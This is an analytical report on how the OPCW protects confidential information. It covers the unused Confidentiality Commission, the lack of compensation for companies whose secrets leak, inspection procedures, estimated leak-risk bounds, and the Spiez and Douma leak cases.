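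The Commission seems never to have heard a real dispute. It first met on 22–26 September 1997 (OPCW, *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission*, 1997). In May 2016, the OPCW (2016) announced that nobody had yet called on the Commission to resolve a dispute. Later statements imply that this was still true but don't confirm it. The OPCW (2018) described the Commission as ready to act "if called upon", and Melono used the same words in May 2024.

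The Commission's rules require its annual reports to include the number of disputes, so those reports should settle the question. However, the public document list on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page includes only the reports of the 1997 and 1998 meetings. The record is therefore clear only up to May 2016. The later evidence is only suggestive, although the 2024 welcome to members at a practice exercise did not mention a recent real case, which would be an odd omission if they had handled one.

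That exercise covered conciliation and arbitration, and staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration helped for the first time. The 2022 amendments to the Commission's procedures only updated references to the rule numbers in the 2017 Policy. If the Commission had a busy caseload, it would probably have found more to change. It still meets regularly and held its twenty-seventh annual meeting in October 2025, according to *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), a copy of OPCW material on the blog Chemical Warfare Victims Day.

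The Commission's lack of cases is only weak evidence that companies' secrets are safe. Serious leaks may have been rare, but victims may also have failed to notice them or been unable to trace them to the OPCW. A government may prefer to settle quietly, since a formal case would show other states that its industry had lost something valuable. The lack of cases also means that nobody knows whether the Commission could deal quickly with a hard one.

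### Who pays a company that loses its secrets

The OPCW doesn't pay compensation for any breach of confidentiality by members of its Secretariat, because paragraph 22 of its Confidentiality Annex frees it from liability. The paragraph makes no exception for deliberate theft or for poor supervision by managers.

Paragraph 22 goes further than the immunity that international organisations usually have. Immunity prevents a court from hearing a claim, and an organisation can waive it. Under paragraph 22, the OPCW would owe nothing even if a court heard the case. The paragraph mentions only breaches by members of the Secretariat, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a burglary by outsiders. But the company would still have to overcome the OPCW's immunity to make that argument in court.

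States had an understandable reason to agree to this, because they fund the OPCW and a claim over one stolen process could be large compared with its budget. The loss then falls on the company, which had to file the declaration and had no say in hiring the inspectors.

Lawyers are debating the same problem for international organisations in general. The UN's International Law Commission (2024), a body of experts that helps develop international law, noted a view among states that there might have to be "a delicate balance" between an organisation's immunity and people's legitimate expectation of a remedy. Oyarzabal (2026) argued in a statement that the main contribution of the Commission's work would be to address this tension. He observed that organisations have far more disputes with private parties than with states or with one another. The Commission is considering draft guidelines, which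 would not by themselves remove paragraph 22 from the chemical treaty.

A harmed company could also ask its own government for compensation. The OPCW's Policy doesn't prescribe states' responsibilities for compensation, but a state and the OPCW may set specific ones in a separate agreement.

### The American claim against the government

The United States filled part of the gap with section 103 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (22 U.S.C. § 6713). It lets a company sue the US government in the Court of Federal Claims for taking its property. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Act applies this principle to trade secrets lost through the Convention.

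Companies can also sue the U.S. government for damages in federal district courts over wrongful acts that American officials or OPCW staff, including inspectors, commit while acting under the Convention. The U.S. Code waives the sovereign immunity that would otherwise block such claims. American taxpayers therefore pay any damages awarded, even when an OPCW inspector was at fault.

The rules of proof in the Court of Federal Claims help a company that can't see what happened inside the OPCW. The company must make a prima facie case, and the burden then shifts to the government to disprove the claim. Under the U.S. Code, the court must consider the information's value, significance and availability, and how far it rests on patents, trade secrets or other intellectual property. It must also consider whether the technology has emerged elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection".

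That last factor lets a company use a competitor's new plant as evidence, even without a witness to the theft. But a company could wrongly blame an inspection for the loss of a secret that a former employee took or a competitor worked out independently. The government can try to prove that one of these happened, but it may need evidence from a foreign company or from confidential OPCW files.

The law also lets the US government bring its own legal actions, at home and abroad, which might recover some of the money from other people. Its sanctions apply to people who disclose or traffic in American companies' confidential information, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §6713*. They also cover senior officers and owners of the companies involved, as well as spouses, minor children and agents. These sanctions could worry a competitor with business in the United States more than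 an OPCW censure would worry an inspector.

The US Code defines the protected information to include chemical structures, plant design processes, operating methods and sales. It must be obtained from an American person, through the US government or through an inspection on American territory. The law would therefore not help an ordinary British company inspected in Britain.

American companies have a gap in their protection too. Their confidential information is exempt from release under the US freedom-of-information law, but *22 USC 6744* still requires the government to provide it to the Secretariat or other States Parties where the Convention calls for this. The right to sue for damages covers the acts of American and OPCW officials, but doesn't mention another government's official who lawfully receives a declaration and passes it to a competitor.

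### One stolen process design

Suppose an inspector visits the imaginary British thiodiglycol factory in March 2027 and secretly copies its process flow diagram, which shows a production route that saves the company £4 million a year. He leaves the OPCW in 2028 and sells the copy to a foreign competitor in 2029. In 2031, the competitor opens a plant with the same unusual arrangement of equipment and cuts its prices, which wipes out the company's advantage.

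The company first has to persuade British officials to complain. If they do, the Director-General must investigate, but there is little evidence to examine. The factory kept the diagram on site, so the Secretariat has no record of who opened it, and every inspector on the team had a good reason to look at it. The competitor could have developed the process itself or learned it from an equipment supplier. The Director-General could reasonably decide that there was no prima facie case, and the company would get nothing. Keeping the diagram at the factory was still sensible, but it made this theft harder to trace.

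Now suppose an employee of the competitor gives British officials an email in which the inspector offered to sell the diagram. That would probably be enough for a prima facie case. Interim measures are of little use, because the inspector no longer draws a salary or has access to files. The Director-General can't search the competitor's offices and has to ask the competitor's government for support, with the Executive Council's approval if necessary. If that government is slow to answer, the British government will receive a progress report after three months. The competitor can keep using the design in the meantime, because the Director-General has no power to stop it.

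If the final report finds a deliberate and serious breach, the Director-General can censure the inspector, bar him from working for the OPCW again and cancel his remaining entitlements. The Policy makes no provision for passing that money to the company. The sale also broke his secrecy agreement, which ran until 2033. But he made that agreement with the Secretariat, so the company might be unable to sue him for breaking it.

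The Director-General could waive the inspector's immunity, since this breach meets the conditions for a waiver. If a country with a suitable law prosecuted the inspector, he might go to prison. A court might also order him to pay compensation, but few former inspectors could cover a loss of £4 million a year.

The company's best chance of recovering its money may be to sue the competitor, which as an ordinary company has no immunity under the Convention. The company would want to use the Director-General's full report as evidence, but that report is confidential and discusses the competitor's country as well as Britain. The Director-General would probably need both governments' written consent to release it to a court, and the competitor's government might refuse. If it did, the company would have to rely on the email and any documents the court could make the competitor produce.

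The British government could also take the OPCW to the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission might find that the theft had cost the company £40 million over ten years and recommend a remedy, but the OPCW could cite paragraph 22 and decline to pay. If British officials believed that the competitor's government had arranged the theft, they could propose binding arbitration between the two states, but a government that had done so would be unlikely to agree.

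If the factory had been in Louisiana, the company could have sued the US government and used the competitor's new plant as evidence. The government might have argued that the sale in 2029 was a private crime by a former inspector, but the copying took place during an official inspection. The British company would have to find a comparable right in British law or ask ministers for a voluntary payment.

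## How chemical companies' secrets have fared in inspections

If an inspector stole a process design, the company would have little chance of recovering its losses, so it matters how often secrets leak during inspections. Negotiators worried about leaks well before they finished the treaty. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported a widely shared view that the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. Earlier agreements had mostly kept inspectors out of factories. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of a missile plant but not go inside. The United States had refused anything more intrusive on grounds of national security.

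### Rehearsals before the treaty

Governments rehearsed inspections at their own sites during the talks to find out what inspectors would see. Most of the national trial inspections that Greco describes took place at military sites, so the secrets at risk were usually military.

Britain ran four of these trials to test random selective access. Inspectors using this method choose some buildings or rooms at random and look inside only those. British officials concluded that a team could effectively inspect even a site that stored nuclear weapons without learning its secrets.

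The method protects secrets but makes inspectors less certain to find a violation. If a site has 100 similar rooms and the inspectors choose 10, the owner keeps 90 closed. If the owner is hiding weapons work in 10 rooms, the inspectors have about a 67% chance of opening at least one of them. If the work fits into a single room, the chance is only 10%. Still, an owner who cheats can't know which rooms the inspectors will pick, and that may be enough to deter a cautious government.

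East Germany proposed a different method, in which inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if these leave doubts. The United States tested this in two trials.

A chemical company has different secrets, such as a catalyst or an unusual sequence of equipment, but much the same methods can protect them. The finished treaty lists several of these methods under "managed access" in Part X of its Verification Annex. A site can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to pick rooms at random. It can also limit the analysis of samples to checking whether listed chemicals are present.

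Negotiators wrote the managed access rules in Part X for challenge inspections, which a state can demand if it suspects another of cheating. But India's National Authority also tells its escort officers to use these rules at a Schedule 2 plant that has no inspection agreement of its own, if the inspectors ask to see more than the usual areas.

Several governments also reported after their trials that hosts and inspectors must cooperate to settle confidentiality problems quickly. Greco thought that selecting sites at random would help, presumably because a company chosen that way has less reason to feel accused. The OPCW now selects Schedule 3 plants and makers of unlisted chemicals at random, with some weighting for geography and type of plant.

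The Confidentiality Annex dates from the same period. France proposed it in 1989 to bring scattered provisions together. An early draft of the classification system sorted information by how widely it could be shared: with the public, with member states, only with the Secretariat, or not at all outside the inspected plant. The OPCW later based its levels on the harm that disclosure could cause. This may have left companies with less protection, because the draft's Secretariat-only category would have kept some data from other governments altogether, and none of the OPCW's present levels can do that.

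### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

The main Western chemical associations backed the treaty in principle but insisted that it protect business information. According to Greco, they became cooperative once the talks gained momentum, after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and improved relations between Washington and Moscow. A treaty then looked likely, so it made more sense for companies to shape the inspections than to oppose them.

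Chemical industry representatives met the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly in Geneva. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, many industry associations offered to monitor and regulate themselves to help bring about the treaty. In June 1991, the main associations gave the negotiators joint proposals on verification.

Companies in many industrial countries were also used to official scrutiny, since health and environmental rules already required strict monitoring. And they would have lost some of their foreign markets to competitors in member countries if their own governments hadn't joined the treaty. States Parties may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the treaty, and they must obtain an end-use certificate before selling Schedule 3 chemicals to those states.

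The industry strongly supported a separate facility agreement for each plant, which would settle in advance what inspectors could see. Sweden objected that these agreements would cost too much and pointed out that without them, the Secretariat wouldn't need to store detailed information about each plant. The treaty is a compromise. Schedule 2 plants have facility agreements unless the state and the OPCW agree that one isn't necessary, while Schedule 3 plants and makers of unlisted chemicals have none.

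### A visit to one plant

Suppose the OPCW decides to inspect the imaginary thiodiglycol factory. Under the procedure that India's National Authority describes, the OPCW must give the British government at least 48 hours' notice and name the inspectors. The government must acknowledge the notice within an hour. The company then has about two days to clear away papers unrelated to thiodiglycol.

At the airport, officials can compare the team's equipment with the OPCW's approved list, check the serial numbers and look for broken seals. They can hold back anything that doesn't match, which makes it harder for an inspector to bring in an instrument that measures more than the inspection requires. They can check the equipment again when the team leaves.

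At the factory, staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the plant's activities, safety measures, access restrictions and confidentiality rules. The British escorts can use this briefing to point out equipment and papers that are sensitive and unrelated to the treaty, before the inspectors see them. The inspectors must consider British proposals for protecting these items, but Britain must still show that the factory complies with the treaty.

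The facility agreement limits what the inspectors can do next. It covers the areas open to the team, the records they may read, sampling, the use of instruments and the storage of confidential papers at the factory. The HIGHLY PROTECTED process flow diagram would be one of those papers, so the inspectors could compare it with the pipes but would have to hand it back.

Suppose the team asks to see a neighbouring building where the company makes a dye by a secret method. If the building is outside the facility agreement, the escorts can negotiate. The company might cover the control panels and let one inspector walk through to confirm that no pipe connects the building to the thiodiglycol plant. If the two sides can't agree, the team notes an unresolved ambiguity in its report, and the OPCW takes it up with the British government later. A company can therefore keep a good deal secret, but refusing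 access may raise suspicion.

After the inspection, the team has 24 hours to review its preliminary findings with the company and the escorts. It gives them a signed document that lists the samples, copies and other materials it is taking away. This may be the company's most useful document from the visit, because it shows what has left the site, except for what the inspectors remember.

The inspectors write their final report within ten days. It may cover only facts relevant to compliance and how well the state cooperated. If necessary, the Secretariat must put the information into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone other than the inspected state.

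Inspections of Schedule 3 plants and makers of unlisted chemicals are much lighter. The government gets 120 hours' notice, the inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours, and the inspectors can read records only if the government agrees. India's National Authority says an inspection of a maker of unlisted chemicals is usually a kind of site tour. Inspectors see much less of these plants, so the lack of a facility agreement matters less.

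### The dispute over samples

A sample can reveal more than a tour of the plant, because a few millilitres from a reactor may contain the catalyst, half-finished products and impurities. A good chemist could use these to work out part of the production route.

Under Part II of the Verification Annex, staff from the site or its government normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and can keep a duplicate. The inspectors should analyse the sample on the spot where possible. If they think it necessary, they can send it to OPCW-designated laboratories, some of which are in other countries.

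The American implementing act of 1998 forbids sending samples from an inspection in the United States to a laboratory outside American territory. This helps companies, because they can't control what a foreign laboratory looks for. But the OPCW would then have to rely on American laboratories to settle a doubt about an American plant. If every state claimed the same right, a state that was making nerve agent would gain the most.

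On-site analysis avoids most of this dispute. At an ordinary plant, inspectors mainly need to know whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, and an instrument that checks only for listed chemicals can show this without identifying the catalyst.

Few industry inspections include sampling. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports six sampling missions for 2025, or 3% of that year's 200 industry inspections. In Britain, one inspection that year included sampling, at a plant that makes unlisted chemicals.

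### The record since 1997

Inspectors completed their 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). They carried out 200 more in each of 2024 and 2025, and another 45 by early March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The total is therefore at least 3,445.

The missing years must add many more inspections. In 2014, the OPCW's members set a target of 241 inspections a year, though the Secretariat had to carry out fewer during the COVID-19 pandemic. If inspectors met the target from 2016 to 2019, the total is at least 4,409. A working figure of 4,400 is therefore reasonable, but probably a little low because it leaves out late 2015 and 2020 to 2023.

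The number of inspections should rise, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. But the Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might keep the OPCW from carrying out all of the 2026 inspections.

| Type of site | Worldwide, 2025 | Britain, 2025 | Britain, 1997–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | 0 | 48 |
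| Schedule 3 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 | 3 | 93 |

Britain also received an inspection of old chemical weapons in 2025. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reported that all five visits ended "without incident or any unresolved issues". This is reassuring about the visits, but British officials can't know whether an inspector will sell a secret years later.

There is no well-known case of a company losing a trade secret through an OPCW inspection. The widely reported OPCW leaks concerned investigations of chemical attacks, not factories. But a smaller breach might appear only in an audit or in the Director-General's annual report on confidentiality, so the lack of a well-known case doesn't show that there have been no breaches.

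### What the silence proves

Even if nobody has ever noticed a leak of a company's secret from any of the 4,400 inspections, the risk could still be above zero. If each inspection has the same small chance *p* of causing a leak, and every leak comes to light, the chance of no leaks in *N* inspections is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The largest *p* that leaves a 5% chance of no leaks is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

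With 4,400 inspections, this upper bound is about 0.07%, or one leak in roughly 1,470 inspections. At 200 inspections a year, that rate would mean a leak about every seven years.

However, victims probably wouldn't notice most leaks. If they noticed only one in ten, the bound would be 30/*N*, or about 0.7% per inspection. At that rate, there would be about four leaks every three years, and about 30 since 1997. Even if there had been ten leaks, there would be a 35% chance that nobody had noticed any.

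Most inspections are short visits to makers of unlisted chemicals and probably put few secrets at risk. About a quarter of the inspections in 2025 were at Schedule 2 sites. If that share was typical, there have been about 1,100 Schedule 2 inspections, and counting only those raises the two bounds to about 0.3% and 2.7%.

For the thiodiglycol factory, which would lose £40 million over ten years if its design were stolen, the lower of the two bounds implies an expected loss of about £110,000 per inspection, and the higher one about £1.1 million. These are the largest losses consistent with the absence of reported leaks, and the real risk may be far smaller. The tenfold gap between them comes entirely from different assumptions about how many leaks go unnoticed, which more inspections would not reveal.

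The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent of one another. One corrupt inspector could copy designs at a dozen plants, and an intruder in the OPCW's computers could steal thousands of declarations. A leak rate per inspection leaves out the risk of such an intrusion. The Secretariat blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails between the Executive Council's sessions in October 2025 and March 2026, according to the OPCW. It also stopped an advanced malware campaign of a kind that could have given the attackers access to confidential information.

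### Why similar rules failed for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no routine inspections. In the late 1990s, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to sites, including commercial ones. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the protocol's draft confidentiality rules as they stood in February 2000.

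The negotiators borrowed heavily from the chemical treaty. The draft had the need-to-know rule, classification by the supplying state, secrecy agreements for staff and a Confidentiality Commission. In several places it was stricter:

- Staff would have promised secrecy for an unlimited time after leaving, instead of five years.
- A state could have refused to let a particular staff member see its confidential data, whereas the chemical treaty only gives it 30 days' notice.
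- The main text expressly allowed a state to start a dispute because a breach had harmed one of its companies.

The United States nevertheless rejected the protocol in July 2001. Donald Mahley, its chief negotiator, told the other delegations that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to show whether states were complying.

The worry about business information was probably genuine. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, and a thief who takes a few cells can grow a working copy. A competitor who steals a chemical sample still has to work out how to make the product. The American pharmaceutical industry also opposed routine visits, whereas the chemical industry had lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

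But trade secrets can't explain the whole decision. The United States had ratified the chemical treaty only four years earlier, even though that treaty's secrecy rules were weaker in some ways. It had then given its companies a right to sue the government for their losses, and it could have taken both steps again.

Its other objections had little to do with companies. American officials doubted that visits would catch cheating, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs in ordinary equipment and destroy the evidence quickly. American agencies were also running secret biodefence projects that visits might have exposed. Mahley said the United States could not support the text even with changes, which suggests that better protection for trade secrets would not have saved it.

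## The OPCW's known leaks: the Spiez report and the Douma documents

The OPCW's two best-known leaks, which came to light between 2018 and 2020, involved no trade secrets. One concerned the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England, and the other an alleged chemical attack in Syria. Both were still tests of the confidentiality rules, because the suspected leakers were a member state in the first case and the OPCW's own inspectors in the second.

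### A foreign minister quotes a laboratory

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. At Britain's request, OPCW experts took samples and sent them to four designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW has approved for such work. The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, a Novichok nerve agent.

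On 12 April, the Secretariat published a short summary and circulated a classified full report to member states. It withheld the laboratories' own reports. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the Director-General, explained that the OPCW doesn't share those with states, to protect the laboratories' identities.

Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, named one of the laboratories, the Swiss one at Spiez, in a speech and quoted what he presented as its conclusions. He said it had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug that had been in American and British service. According to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, he argued that BZ fitted the victims' symptoms better and asked why the OPCW had left it out of its report. Intel Today's *Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov* (2018) quotes him as saying that Russia was able to receive confidential information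 and would not keep it secret because it concerned questions of life and death.

Üzümcü replied at a meeting of the Executive Council on 18 April that the laboratories had found a precursor of BZ only in a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. The OPCW uses such samples to check that a laboratory correctly detects what is in them, and this one was unrelated to the Salisbury samples. Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog’s Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018).

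It isn't clear how much of the laboratory's report Lavrov had. Nadine Olivieri Lozano, speaking for Switzerland at the same meeting, said that a Spiez report would not have contained the kind of language he quoted (*Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano*, 2018). She called such actions "absolutely unacceptable" but did not confirm that Spiez had taken part. Lavrov was right that a laboratory had found the precursor, so he probably had some inside information.

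Russia might have received part of it lawfully. Üzümcü said that the findings on the precursor were reflected in "the report", which could mean the classified one that member states received. But Russia would still have had a duty to keep those findings confidential, and the OPCW had refused its request to name the laboratories. The Swiss laboratory's name was not hard to guess, though. *Novichok between opinion and fact*, an analysis on the arms control blog The Trench, points out that the Swiss foreign ministry had all but revealed it in March. It also calls Lavrov's disclosure unprecedented.

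### The attempted intrusion

On 13 April 2018, the day before Lavrov's speech, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers next to the OPCW's headquarters as they tried to hack into its network. The Netherlands expelled them and, in October, made the case public. Russia denied that the men had been spying, and Lavrov called their trip routine.

An attempt that failed on 13 April can't explain what Lavrov read out on 14 April, but an earlier intrusion might. Al-Bab's *Questions of Confidentiality*, a chapter of an online book that is highly critical of Russia's conduct, says that Russian agents had also been snooping on the Spiez laboratory. Fernando Arias, who succeeded Üzümcü in July 2018, said that the OPCW had been a target before. Someone inside the laboratory or the Secretariat could also have passed the information on. No public evidence establishes which of these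 happened.

### Why no breach case followed

The OPCW's Policy requires the Director-General to investigate when there is sufficient indication of a violation. A foreign minister quoting a secret report in a speech seems as clear an indication as any. Yet the OPCW's *Report of the Fifty-Ninth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2018) lists statements by 45 delegations but no breach procedure. No investigation is publicly known to have taken place since. The Secretariat could have held one quietly, because the Policy doesn't require it to publish the result.

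There were several reasons not to pursue a formal case. The best evidence was in Moscow, and the OPCW would have had to ask Russia to explain its own conduct. Russia also had a seat on the Council that would have considered a response. Switzerland could have brought a dispute with Russia to the Confidentiality Commission, but only with Russia's agreement, and the Policy lists no penalties for states. A formal case might also have confirmed that Spiez had analysed the samples, one of the facts the OPCW wanted to protect.

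Üzümcü also told the Council that the Secretariat would not respond publicly to statements by member states, even critical ones. The rule is sensible for a body that must work with all its members, but it gives an advantage to a government willing to break confidence. A Spiez spokesman told TASS that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW prevented him from commenting (*Swiss Spiez Laboratory ‘bound to OPCW for confidentiality’, says spokesperson*). So the laboratory could neither confirm nor deny the claim, and the OPCW took four days to explain the control sample.

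A chemical company could face the same problem. If a foreign official misquoted the imaginary thiodiglycol factory's declaration to suggest that the factory was hiding production, the Secretariat would probably say little in public. The company could publish its real figures to clear its name, but that would reveal the information it wanted to keep secret.

### How the Douma documents became public

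The second case began with an alleged chemical attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, whose job was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had. In its final report of 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Syria and Russia said that rebels had staged the attack.

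Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector and engineer, had disagreed with the mission about two gas cylinders found in the town. In an assessment dated 27 February 2019, he wrote that they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The mission's report didn't mention his assessment. Around 13 May, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics, published it online.

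Arias had first seen signs in March that the document might have left the Secretariat. On 28 May, he told member states that he had enough evidence to authorise an investigation, according to SABC News. The investigation ran from July 2019 to February 2020.

The Deputy Director-General led the investigation with two investigators from outside the organisation, as she told member states in her opening remarks (OPCW, 2020). Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW asked in its *Note Verbal* (2020) what would stop these outsiders from leaking too. The Secretariat replied that they had signed secrecy agreements, received security training and used encrypted laptops, and that all the evidence stayed with the OPCW.

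In October 2019, a former inspector using the name "Alex" told a panel of sympathetic experts that officials had manipulated the evidence from Douma. Over the following weeks, ten more documents came out on WikiLeaks. Al-Bab identifies "Alex" as Brendan Whelan, who had helped write the mission's interim report in 2018, and says that the investigators widened their inquiry to cover his activities.

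### What the investigators found

The investigators interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff and some outsiders, and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to the two men only as Inspector A and Inspector B to protect their right to due process, although their names were already widely known.

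In July 2018, Henderson (Inspector A) had asked companies about an engineering study of the cylinders. The mission's team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. According to the investigators, he engaged university professors anyway and let them believe they were working for the OPCW. In September, he got written permission from a senior official who didn't know about the team leader's instruction. He told the official he would share only open-source material.

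He visited the professors twice while on leave and gave them a USB drive. A forensic examination showed that the drive held documents and images classified as HIGHLY PROTECTED at the time. He also sent the professors drafts from his personal email account, and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who, in the investigators' view, did not need to know its contents.

Whelan (Inspector B) left the OPCW in August 2018. The investigators found that he kept contacting staff afterwards, including some who had no need to know, to discuss HIGHLY PROTECTED information about Douma. A former official can therefore commit a breach by talking to people who still work for the OPCW, even if the information goes no further.

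The investigators didn't establish who had given Henderson's assessment to the academics. They found too little evidence against either man. Both had refused to cooperate, and Henderson would not name the people he had shown the assessment to. The Secretariat's access records can't have helped much, since drafts had passed through a private email account. The report makes no finding about who gave documents to WikiLeaks.

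Russia may also have seen the document before it became public. Al-Bab compares it with a letter that Russia sent to the OPCW on 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before publication, and finds sentences with the same argument and almost the same structure. The similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show who passed the document on.

The investigators called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated" and considered them serious. Their reasons for considering them serious are weaker than their evidence about the USB drive. One of their main reasons was that others had used the assessment to question the OPCW's competence and credibility, but most of that damage followed from a publication they couldn't attribute to either man. Carrying HIGHLY PROTECTED files out of the organisation would have been serious even if nobody had published them.

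In response, the OPCW announced that all staff would have to take confidentiality training and state each year that they understood their obligations. It also began reviewing its Policy, confidentiality manual and code of conduct, and comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations. The review doesn't seem to have produced a new Policy, since the current text dates from 2017.

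### Whistle-blowers or not

Arias told member states that the two men were not whistle-blowers. He said they couldn't accept that the evidence didn't support their views, and that they took matters into their own hands when they failed to persuade their colleagues. He also said they knew only part of the evidence. Whelan had left six months before the final report, and Henderson had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the assessments by three outside experts. The investigators said Whelan had also agreed in writing to the interim report.

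The inspectors' supporters reply that the OPCW suppressed evidence and then used its secrecy rules to punish the people who objected. The journalist Maté presents Henderson's side at length in *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers*. Henderson said he had deployed to Douma five times. He also said the chief of cabinet had told him he didn't see why both engineering studies couldn't go ahead, which Henderson took as permission. He added that expert colleagues had reviewed his assessment at his request.

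That review could well be the disclosure to seven colleagues described in the investigators' report. An engineer who disagrees with an official finding would naturally ask other specialists to look for mistakes. But under the need-to-know rule, the organisation decides which specialists may look.

The supporters also objected to a meeting on 5 July 2018 at which American officials presented their case on Douma to members of the mission. "Alex" regarded the meeting as unacceptable pressure. The Secretariat told Syria that such meetings had a legal basis because the Executive Council had asked states to give the mission any relevant information.

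At an informal UN meeting that Russia convened in January 2020, Henderson said he was not a whistle-blower, though his supporters called him one. He said he held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to resolve the matter (United Nations, 2020).

The evidence about the USB drive supports the OPCW's charge of a breach, regardless of who is right about Douma. It doesn't show whether the inspectors' complaint was justified, because the investigators never examined whether the mission had dealt properly with Henderson's findings. The Secretariat told Syria that assessing the content of the information was outside the investigation's scope.

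### The sanctions and the appeal

The OPCW censured both men in 2020, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* adds that the OPCW barred Whelan from working for it again. The Policy's penalties for former staff include both measures.

Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation in Geneva, which hears disputes between international organisations and their staff. In about November 2025, the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022. It found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process. He had first asked for €350,000 in moral damages and received €20,000, plus €2,000 in costs.

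The tribunal did not decide whether his claims about Douma were right. Whelan (2026) himself wrote that the ruling wasn't an absolute win. Commentators disagree about what the OPCW now has to withdraw. ScheerPost (2026), which supports the inspectors, said the order concerns the decision against Whelan, while Al-Bab took it to cover the investigation report as well. The investigation report was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026.

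The ruling is awkward for the OPCW, which had said it followed its procedures strictly. It also matters to companies, because an inspector who really had sold a process design could escape a sanction in the same way if the OPCW mishandled the charges. A former inspector whom the OPCW treats unfairly can win damages at a tribunal, but under paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex, a company whose secrets are leaked by OPCW staff gets nothing from the organisation.

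### Whether a dissenter had a lawful channel

Because of the need-to-know rule, an inspector who thinks a report is wrong has to persuade managers and, in the end, the Director-General, who is responsible for the report.

Henderson says he tried this, raising his concerns with at least six senior officials, one of whom warned of consequences if Henderson went over his head to Arias. He asked for a technical discussion with the people who wrote the report and the three outside experts, but managers refused. He gave a dossier to the acting head of the internal oversight office, which later rejected it. When he put a copy of his assessment in the document registry, the chief of cabinet ordered it removed, along with all traces of its delivery. These details come largely from Henderson and a sympathetic journalist, but the investigators' report neither disputes nor mentions them.

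The OPCW can answer that it gave Henderson an outlet. Arias said the assessment pointed to who was responsible, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate. He therefore had Henderson advised to give it to the Investigation and Identification Team, a newer OPCW body that looks for the perpetrators of chemical attacks. The team met Henderson in March 2019 and accepted a copy.

That route was lawful and probably useful to an investigator who wanted the document. It was much less useful to Henderson, because the mission had already published its final report and nobody was required to tell him why it had rejected his reasoning. But he had not waited for these channels to fail. He finished his assessment in January 2019 with the professors' help, so he must have shared material with them before most of the refusals he describes.

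Whelan's case suggests that even writing to the Director-General, the most obvious way to raise an objection, carries some risk. Whelan did so after the final report came out, to challenge it. The investigators didn't call his letter a breach, but they cited it as evidence that he wanted to keep influencing the investigation. A serving inspector who read that passage might reasonably hesitate to write a similar letter.

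The need-to-know rule also weakened both sides' arguments about the evidence. Arias discounted the inspectors' views because they had seen only part of the file, but the rule is designed to stop most people from seeing all of it. Nearly every dissenter under such a rule will have incomplete information, including those who have found a real mistake.

### What secrecy cost in trust

The OPCW had good reasons to keep much of the Douma file secret. Witnesses could have faced reprisals, and governments might have put pressure on experts whose names became known. But the secrecy left outsiders unable to check how the mission had reached its findings. Russia asked for the experts' reports, and when the OPCW refused on security grounds, Russia suggested that there had been no experts.

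The OPCW's first response to the leak made things worse. According to Al-Bab, its press office said little more than that an internal investigation was under way, and almost a month passed before Arias's fuller account became public. The investigation also tended to confirm that the document was authentic, since the OPCW would be unlikely to look for the source of a forgery like this. Syria emphasized this in its questions. In April 2019, before the leak, Russia had sent the OPCW a critique of the Douma report and asked for it to become an official document. This led the OPCW to publish a detailed reply, despite its policy of avoiding public arguments with members.

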